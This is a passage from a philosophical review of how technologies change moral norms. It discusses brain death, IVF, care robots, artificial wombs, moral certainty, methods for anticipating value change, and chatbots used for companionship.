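Brain death is their main example. By the 1960s doctors could use mechanical ventilators, with artificial feeding and hydration, to keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had irreversibly stopped. Such patients were alive if death meant the end of heartbeat and breathing. The concept of brain death became more widely accepted after a Harvard Medical School committee reported on the question in 1968. If these patients were dead, doctors could disconnect them from life support, and surgeons could remove organs in good condition without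 breaking the "dead donor rule", which says that taking organs must not cause the donor's death. Danaher and Sætra treat the ventilator as a case of new options. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink do not dispute this, but think it does not explain how the options acquired their moral significance.

Doctors could instead have gone on calling these patients alive and argued that taking their organs was justified anyway. The ventilator would have created the same options, but the new norm would have allowed doctors to end some lives to save others. It is harder to show that the concept caused the change. People who already wanted to allow transplants had a reason to redefine death, so the concept may partly have expressed a moral decision they had already made.

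In the other example, people extended an existing concept, reproductive autonomy. It was already important in legal arguments about contraception and abortion when the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978. The technique eventually enabled infertile people, same-sex couples and single people to have children. In the 1990s John A. Robertson and other scholars defended the choice to have children this way as a matter of reproductive autonomy, and therefore as a moral right. Several countries now protect this right in law, although its scope is still disputed.

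Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink call concepts second-order mediators rather than a fourth domain in the taxonomy, because concepts play a part in decisions, relationships and perception alike. Technology changes one of these domains, and concepts then shape the moral effects. Concepts can also hold back moral change. If people keep applying the concept of a moral agent only to humans, they can live with highly capable robots without giving the robots moral rights. Legal and political institutions may play a similar role.

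The reply distinguishes three theses about how much moral change depends on concepts. The weak thesis is that concepts often mediate moral change but need not. For instance, people might come to expect quick responses to messages without ever thinking of this as a duty. According to the moderate thesis, this becomes a moral change only when people apply a concept such as duty to it. The strong thesis requires the concepts themselves to change, as the concept of ownership might if people extended it to objects in virtual worlds. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink find the moderate thesis plausible, though their argument needs only the weak one.

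Under the moderate thesis, a change counts as moral only if it involves moral concepts, so the importance of concepts is partly a matter of definition. The thesis also fits poorly with the 2022 definition of a technomoral revolution. If a whole country gave up meat because the substitutes tasted better, that definition could count the change as a revolution, but the moderate thesis would not count it as a moral change.

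Whichever thesis is right, the choice of concept can matter a good deal to the people it describes. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* gives the example of sharing intimate images of others without consent, which smartphones and dating apps have made easier. The common name for this, "revenge porn", reflects the perpetrator's point of view, because it suggests that the victim did something to deserve revenge. In *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026) make the general point for a wider audience and add the examples of autonomous weapons, which strain the concept of responsibility, and gene editing, which strains the concept of health.

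### Disruption and niches in later work

*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* also develops the idea of a niche, which it describes as a stable pattern in how a group or person relates to their environment. On this account, a disruptive technology breaks the pattern so badly that small adjustments are not enough. This combines two of the roles in the 2022 paper by treating a destabilised norm and a technomoral niche as different stages of the same pattern. It also means that a technology is disruptive only for particular people over a particular period, not in itself. The pistol, for instance, may have spoiled duelling for aristocrats while giving other men an opportunity.

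People whose niche breaks down can alter their surroundings, move elsewhere or adapt. All of these take resources, so people with few are likely to suffer most, and the disruption can deepen existing inequalities. Hopster and colleagues had considered moral change only in whole societies and said little about whom it harms. The newer account also covers individuals, but this makes it very broad, with examples ranging from the control of fire to notifications that interrupt someone's concentration.

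Researchers still disagree about what should count as disruption. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) offer a new definition, meant to pick out technologies that need ethical analysis because they are socially disruptive. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about technologies for managing emergencies, argues against designers who treat values as fixed requirements. It lists several ways a change in values can be disruptive, including cases where people settle into new routines without much debate.

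Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, defines disruption much more strictly, as the loss of "deep agreement", the shared ways of judging that make productive argument possible. Nickel and colleagues had linked disruption to moral uncertainty and the heated inquiry it provokes, but Lane regards heated argument between people with something at stake as a sign of healthy moral inquiry. If cultivated meat ended livestock farming and nobody found the change morally confusing, Lane would consider it momentous but not disruptive. Hopster and colleagues also allow for disruption that never becomes a revolution, so disruption and revolution can apparently occur without each other.

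Lane also doubts that anyone can explain or predict disruption by examining a technology's features. Lane admits that this is a drawback, because a good account of disruption would ideally explain what causes it and help people prepare. But the argument applies to disruption, not to every moral effect of technology. The economists who studied the plough, for instance, did not need to know when a community's deep agreement would break down.

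## Julia Hermann's work and the anticipation of moral change driven by AI

Julia Hermann, a philosopher at the University of Twente who co-wrote *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, studies what happens to people while technology changes their morality. In her view, we know that some moral norms will change, but not which ones or how. Bauer and Hermann (2022), in *Technomoral Resilience as a Goal of Moral Education*, conclude that people need a general ability to cope with such change, which they call technomoral resilience.

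They do not think all of morality is open to change. Every known society prohibits murder and lying, and they expect such rules to survive unless human life itself changes radically. But the rules vary in whom they protect and what counts as keeping them. For example, the Ifugao, a people of the northern Philippines, have a law against killing that does not cover strangers. Basic concepts also change. "Dignity" once referred to noble rank and now usually means the worth of every person.

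### Care robots and technomoral resilience

Bauer and Hermann's main example is the care of elderly people. Some robots already lift patients, and others talk them through daily routines. Over 80% of Danish care institutions use PARO, a robotic therapy animal, although people generally accept robots that lift or clean more readily than social ones. Bauer and Hermann think economic pressure and a shortage of carers make the spread of care robots likely, though not inevitable. They expect three moral changes if it happens.

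One is a change in what "good care" means. Following the care ethicist Joan Tronto, they describe good care as a sequence in which a carer notices a need, takes responsibility for it, meets it competently and then sees how the person responds. Many people believe only humans can do this well, partly because human touch expresses mutual recognition. Once a robot does some of the work, carers have to ask which steps need a human. Today's young people, who are used to digital devices, may answer differently when they are old, and may even demand robots.

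Responsibility would also change. When a nurse operates a lifting robot, the patient's safety depends on both of them, so Bauer and Hermann hold that nurse and robot share responsibility for it. They mean that people can attribute responsibility, in a new sense, to the two together, not that a robot can bear it alone. This new sense needs more explanation than they give it, because after an accident a family wants someone who can answer for what happened, which a robot cannot do.

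Finally, carers may come to see themselves differently. A nurse who used to feel wholly responsible for a patient's well-being might feel jointly responsible with a machine. Bauer and Hermann expect some nurses to find this distressing and imagine one going through a kind of identity crisis.

Resilience is the capacity to regain stability after such a disturbance, though not necessarily the same stability as before. Nursing scholars already used "moral resilience" for the ability to get through dilemmas such as triage. Bauer and Hermann extend the term to long-term changes in moral standards. They apply it to practices as well as individuals, and warn that people who adapt too readily to every disturbance can prevent changes that a practice needs.

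In their example, a resilient nurse is willing to work with a lifting robot but does not embrace it uncritically. The nurse tries it on different tasks, watches how patients react, and works out with colleagues and patients how to protect trust and privacy. A resilient patient experiments too, and tells the staff which tasks a human should still do.

Bauer and Hermann want schools and professional courses to teach three capacities:

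- **Moral imagination.** Students play through future scenarios, for instance by building a model of a high-tech nursing home, and learn a richer vocabulary for their moral reactions.
- **Critical reflection.** They give and assess reasons about these scenarios and about technologies they already use, and question concepts such as autonomy and good care.
- **Maintaining moral agency under disturbance.** They rehearse difficult situations in a safe setting and think about their own part in shaping the change.

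Bauer and Hermann have not tested this programme. They cite studies in which healthcare staff felt less moral distress after learning to use ethical theories to name what was troubling them, but those studies were not about new technology. They also concede that people may acquire part of the third capacity only through painful experience.

Critics of resilience say that it turns social problems into personal ones, so that an underpaid carer has to adapt to whatever technology management buys. Bauer and Hermann reply that resilient people help to decide how a technology is used, and sometimes rightly oppose it, rather than passively enduring it. They also call for better pay for carers and want designers to work with carers and patients. This does not fully answer the objection, because nurses' ability to shape the change depends largely on their employers, and a course in moral imagination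 does not give them a say in what a care home buys.

### Moral certainty and deep disagreement

Bauer and Hermann say that technology can shake a carer's moral self-understanding. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Moral Certainty*, Hermann (2023) describes what underlies that self-understanding. A competent carer does not question whether an old person's needs matter. Hermann calls such unquestioned ways of feeling, thinking and acting moral certainty, adapting an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. People show this certainty in what they do, as unreflectively as Wittgenstein takes hold of a towel. It comes partly from instinct and partly from training.

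Hermann compares a certainty to an axis, which exists only through the movement around it. Some certainties are universal, such as the wrongness of killing, while others belong to a particular group or practice. Wittgenstein compared the ground of people's thinking to a riverbank, made partly of rock and partly of sand that the water shifts. Hermann suggests that technology can now speed up this gradual change so much that it becomes a disruption. Care robots, for instance, challenge the certainty that good care must come from humans.

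Her other main case is the artificial womb. Researchers in Eindhoven, who are developing one for premature babies, expected to have a prototype by the end of the decade. Hermann also considers the more speculative possibility of a whole pregnancy outside the body. That would remove the certainty that everyone was once in their mother's womb, and might weaken the belief that a mother should be her child's main carer.

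The difficulty with the care-robot example is that people already argue about whether robots can provide good care, so the belief that they cannot is hardly beyond question. The conviction that old people's needs matter looks much firmer, but the robots do not obviously threaten it. Hermann could answer that the arguments show the disruption has begun, and she does take her own chapter as a sign that moral routines are already unsettled. But then she would need evidence that, before the robots came, carers took for granted that robots could not provide good care. She also declines to divide certainties into more and less basic ones, which makes it hard to say how deep a disruption goes.

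In 2025 Hermann extended this account to deep disagreement, which argument cannot settle because the parties lack shared concepts or commitments. She places certainty, deep disagreement and deep disruption all at the level of the practices on which people's other practices rest. In her view, how fundamental something is depends on how much else is connected to it. With artificial wombs, for example, people who disagreed about what a mother is would probably also disagree about birth, parental duties and family law.

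Hermann thinks technology can cause deep disagreement by disrupting the concepts people share, but that people can rebuild common ground if they keep dealing with one another and work together to put their moral experience into words. This may lead to moral progress, for example if they recognise and correct an epistemic injustice, which is a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge. A doctor commits one by dismissing what a patient says because of who the patient is. In *Moral Progress through Disruption* (2021), Hermann had already suggested that care robots and artificial wombs might disrupt social practices in ways that help moral progress.

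Björkholm (2025), in *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*, is less hopeful, arguing that widespread deep disagreement can hinder moral progress because the parties fail to engage in rational conversation. The two views are compatible, since Hermann says only that progress is possible, but Björkholm's argument casts doubt on the step where people keep talking. It is also unclear who decides that a change was progress, since people who disagree this deeply may not share a standard for judging it.

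### Uncertainty or lost agreement

Nickel and colleagues instead locate the disturbance in the moral uncertainty that leads people into collective inquiry. They add that it affects some people more than others, which they call "differential disruption". When home pregnancy tests appeared in the 1970s, many prospective parents were glad to find out early and in private. Doctors worried that women would misuse the tests, and in 1976 one practitioner wrote to a public health journal asking for legislation to limit them. Women who bought the tests risked gossip, and many travelled to another town to avoid it.

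Their history of brain death shows uncertainty spreading through society. In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance on comatose patients kept alive by ventilators. He left the definition of death to doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement.

Lane objects that heated inquiry is often healthy, and also argues that this account is not social enough because it treats a group's uncertainty as the sum of its members' uncertainties. The ventilator case supports this second criticism, since a doctor who had privately decided that a patient was dead could hardly act on that judgment if colleagues and the family disagreed. However, Nickel and colleagues also say that an inquiry succeeds only when the group accepts the answer, so they and Lane disagree less than it first appears.

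Hermann is closer to Lane, since both draw on Wittgenstein and think disruption can reach the shared background that makes argument possible. Unlike Lane, Hermann wants to trace how particular technologies help to form and dissolve certainties. The accounts may fit different cases. The anaesthetists of 1957 did not know how to classify their patients, but they shared enough moral ground to ask the same question. Uncertainty is more useful in practice for foreseeing moral change because it leaves traces in letters, interviews and newspapers, whereas people may not notice a certainty until they start to lose it.

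Disruption has downsides even when it turns out well. Anderson and colleagues argue that it makes finding moral bearings and coordinating with one another harder, and that some people may have fewer resources than others for overcoming these difficulties. Technomoral resilience could be one of those resources. For example, a nurse with a permanent contract and paid training has time to experiment with a robot that an agency worker on a single shift lacks.

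### Anticipating changes in values

Resilience prepares people for changes they cannot foresee, but some researchers also want to narrow down what might happen. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* is of limited help here because it has no AI case and no forecasting method. Hopster, one of its authors, proposed an approach separately in *Future value change* (2022), which starts from the philosopher John Danaher's plan to explore systematically how human values might develop. Such exploration is difficult because almost anything is conceivable, including a world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees.

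Hopster would therefore consider only "realistic possibilities", which must be compatible with what we know and have some positive reason to be taken seriously, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. To find them, Hopster recommends looking for things that might gain or lose moral significance, as sustainability gained it in the late twentieth century and chastity lost much of it. Researchers should also ask which problems societies will face, because norms often develop in response to problems, and study what keeps values stable. They should look for early signs of change too, although Hopster admits that there is little theory about these signs. For instance, nobody knows whether moral disagreement reliably comes before moral change.

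Hopster draws on climate science rather than trying to assign probabilities to value changes. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought it highly unlikely that the Atlantic current system would collapse this century, but planners should still consider a collapse because it is realistic and would be disastrous. Similarly, ethicists should first identify the value changes that would do the most harm and then check whether they are realistic. If they are, engineers should make their designs adaptable.

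This is a sensible way to use limited foresight, but it depends on knowing which changes would be harmful, and people can judge that only by their current values. For example, a Victorian using the method might have put the decline of chastity at the top of the list of harmful changes.

Seth Lazar discusses the wider objections to such work in his essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. On moral grounds, critics say that researchers who assume AI will become very powerful help companies market it and distract attention from people it harms today, and that those who study only catastrophes have nothing to offer if none occurs. Critics also question what forecasters can know, since they often infer a technology's effects from its properties while ignoring the society that will use it, and their record is poor. Some predicted,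 for instance, that recommendation algorithms would trap everyone in echo chambers, but the effects proved much more complicated.

Lazar replies that researchers can make conditional claims instead of predictions. They can suppose that a plausible extension of today's AI acquires some ability, and ask which of its features would make good or bad outcomes more likely under present institutions. They can do this without accepting any company's forecast. Waiting is risky, because companies can release a new model to billions of people through a software update. Lazar also argues that early warnings about biased algorithms reduced the harm those algorithms did. That is plausible but hard to verify, since a successful warning and a false alarm both end with less harm than people feared.

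Lazar's method has a further problem when applied to moral change. It holds the social environment roughly fixed, but that environment includes the norms that may change. Holding it fixed is reasonable over a few years. For more radical changes, Lazar suggests working out the steps by which AI might transform today's society. This is better than simply imagining the result, but much more speculative than assuming a roughly fixed environment.

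### Chatbots as companions

The five roles from the 2022 paper can supply conditional claims of this kind. Reliance on chatbots for company is a useful case because the technology already exists while its moral effects are still unclear. ChatGPT had passed 400 million weekly users by February 2025, but we cannot tell from that figure how many of them want company, or whether they consider a chatbot a proper substitute for a friend. The table sets out what one might expect from each role.

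| Role of technology | What to expect | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Changes action spaces | More people confide in a machine, especially those with nobody else to talk to | Whether they see other people less |
| Alters payoff structures | Use grows as chatbots become better company, since they ask for little in return | Whether people come to value human friendship less |
| Destabilises norms | People argue about whether companionship has to be mutual | Whether relying on a chatbot becomes respectable or embarrassing |
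| Creates moral niches | New norms last longer if children grow up with chatbots and care services depend on them | Which norms these are, and how long they take to form |
| Serves empowerment or repression | Companies use chatbots to promote such relationships, and critics publish conversations to discredit them | Which side prevails |

The expectations about action spaces and payoffs are the firmest, but they mainly concern behaviour, and a technology can be in use without people approving of it. PARO is common in Danish care institutions although people are warier of social robots than of lifting machines, and a care home may buy a robot that its residents did not ask for.

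Changes in destabilised norms are harder to predict, because a practice can gain or lose approval as it spreads. In Hopster and colleagues' account, duelling lost prestige as it spread, whereas sex outside marriage became more acceptable. If millions of people rely on chatbots for company, the stigma might fade, or the habit might come to be seen as a poor substitute for friendship, used by people who cannot find friends. We cannot tell which from the roles, and it probably depends on who takes up the habit and how others already regard them.

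People can also change their habits without changing their moral beliefs. As with the diner and the meat substitute, it would help to see what happens when the new option disappears. Suppose a company shuts down its chatbot. Users who look for companionship elsewhere may have changed only their habits. If users instead think the company wronged them by ending a relationship, or wronged the chatbot itself, their moral beliefs have probably changed too.

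Their reaction may depend partly on what they call the chatbot. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink argue that concepts mediate the moral effects of technology, and none of the five roles covers this. People who call a chatbot a friend may ask whether it is loyal, while those who call it a health product will ask whether it is safe and effective.

Hopster's risk-based method suggests looking in particular at the possibility that families stop feeling obliged to visit lonely relatives because a chatbot keeps the relatives company. The chatbot could plausibly have this effect by making visits seem less necessary. But expectations could also rise, as they may have with washing machines, and relatives might expect more of the visits they do get. To find out, researchers would have to follow families over several years and ask them how often they visit and what they think they owe one another.
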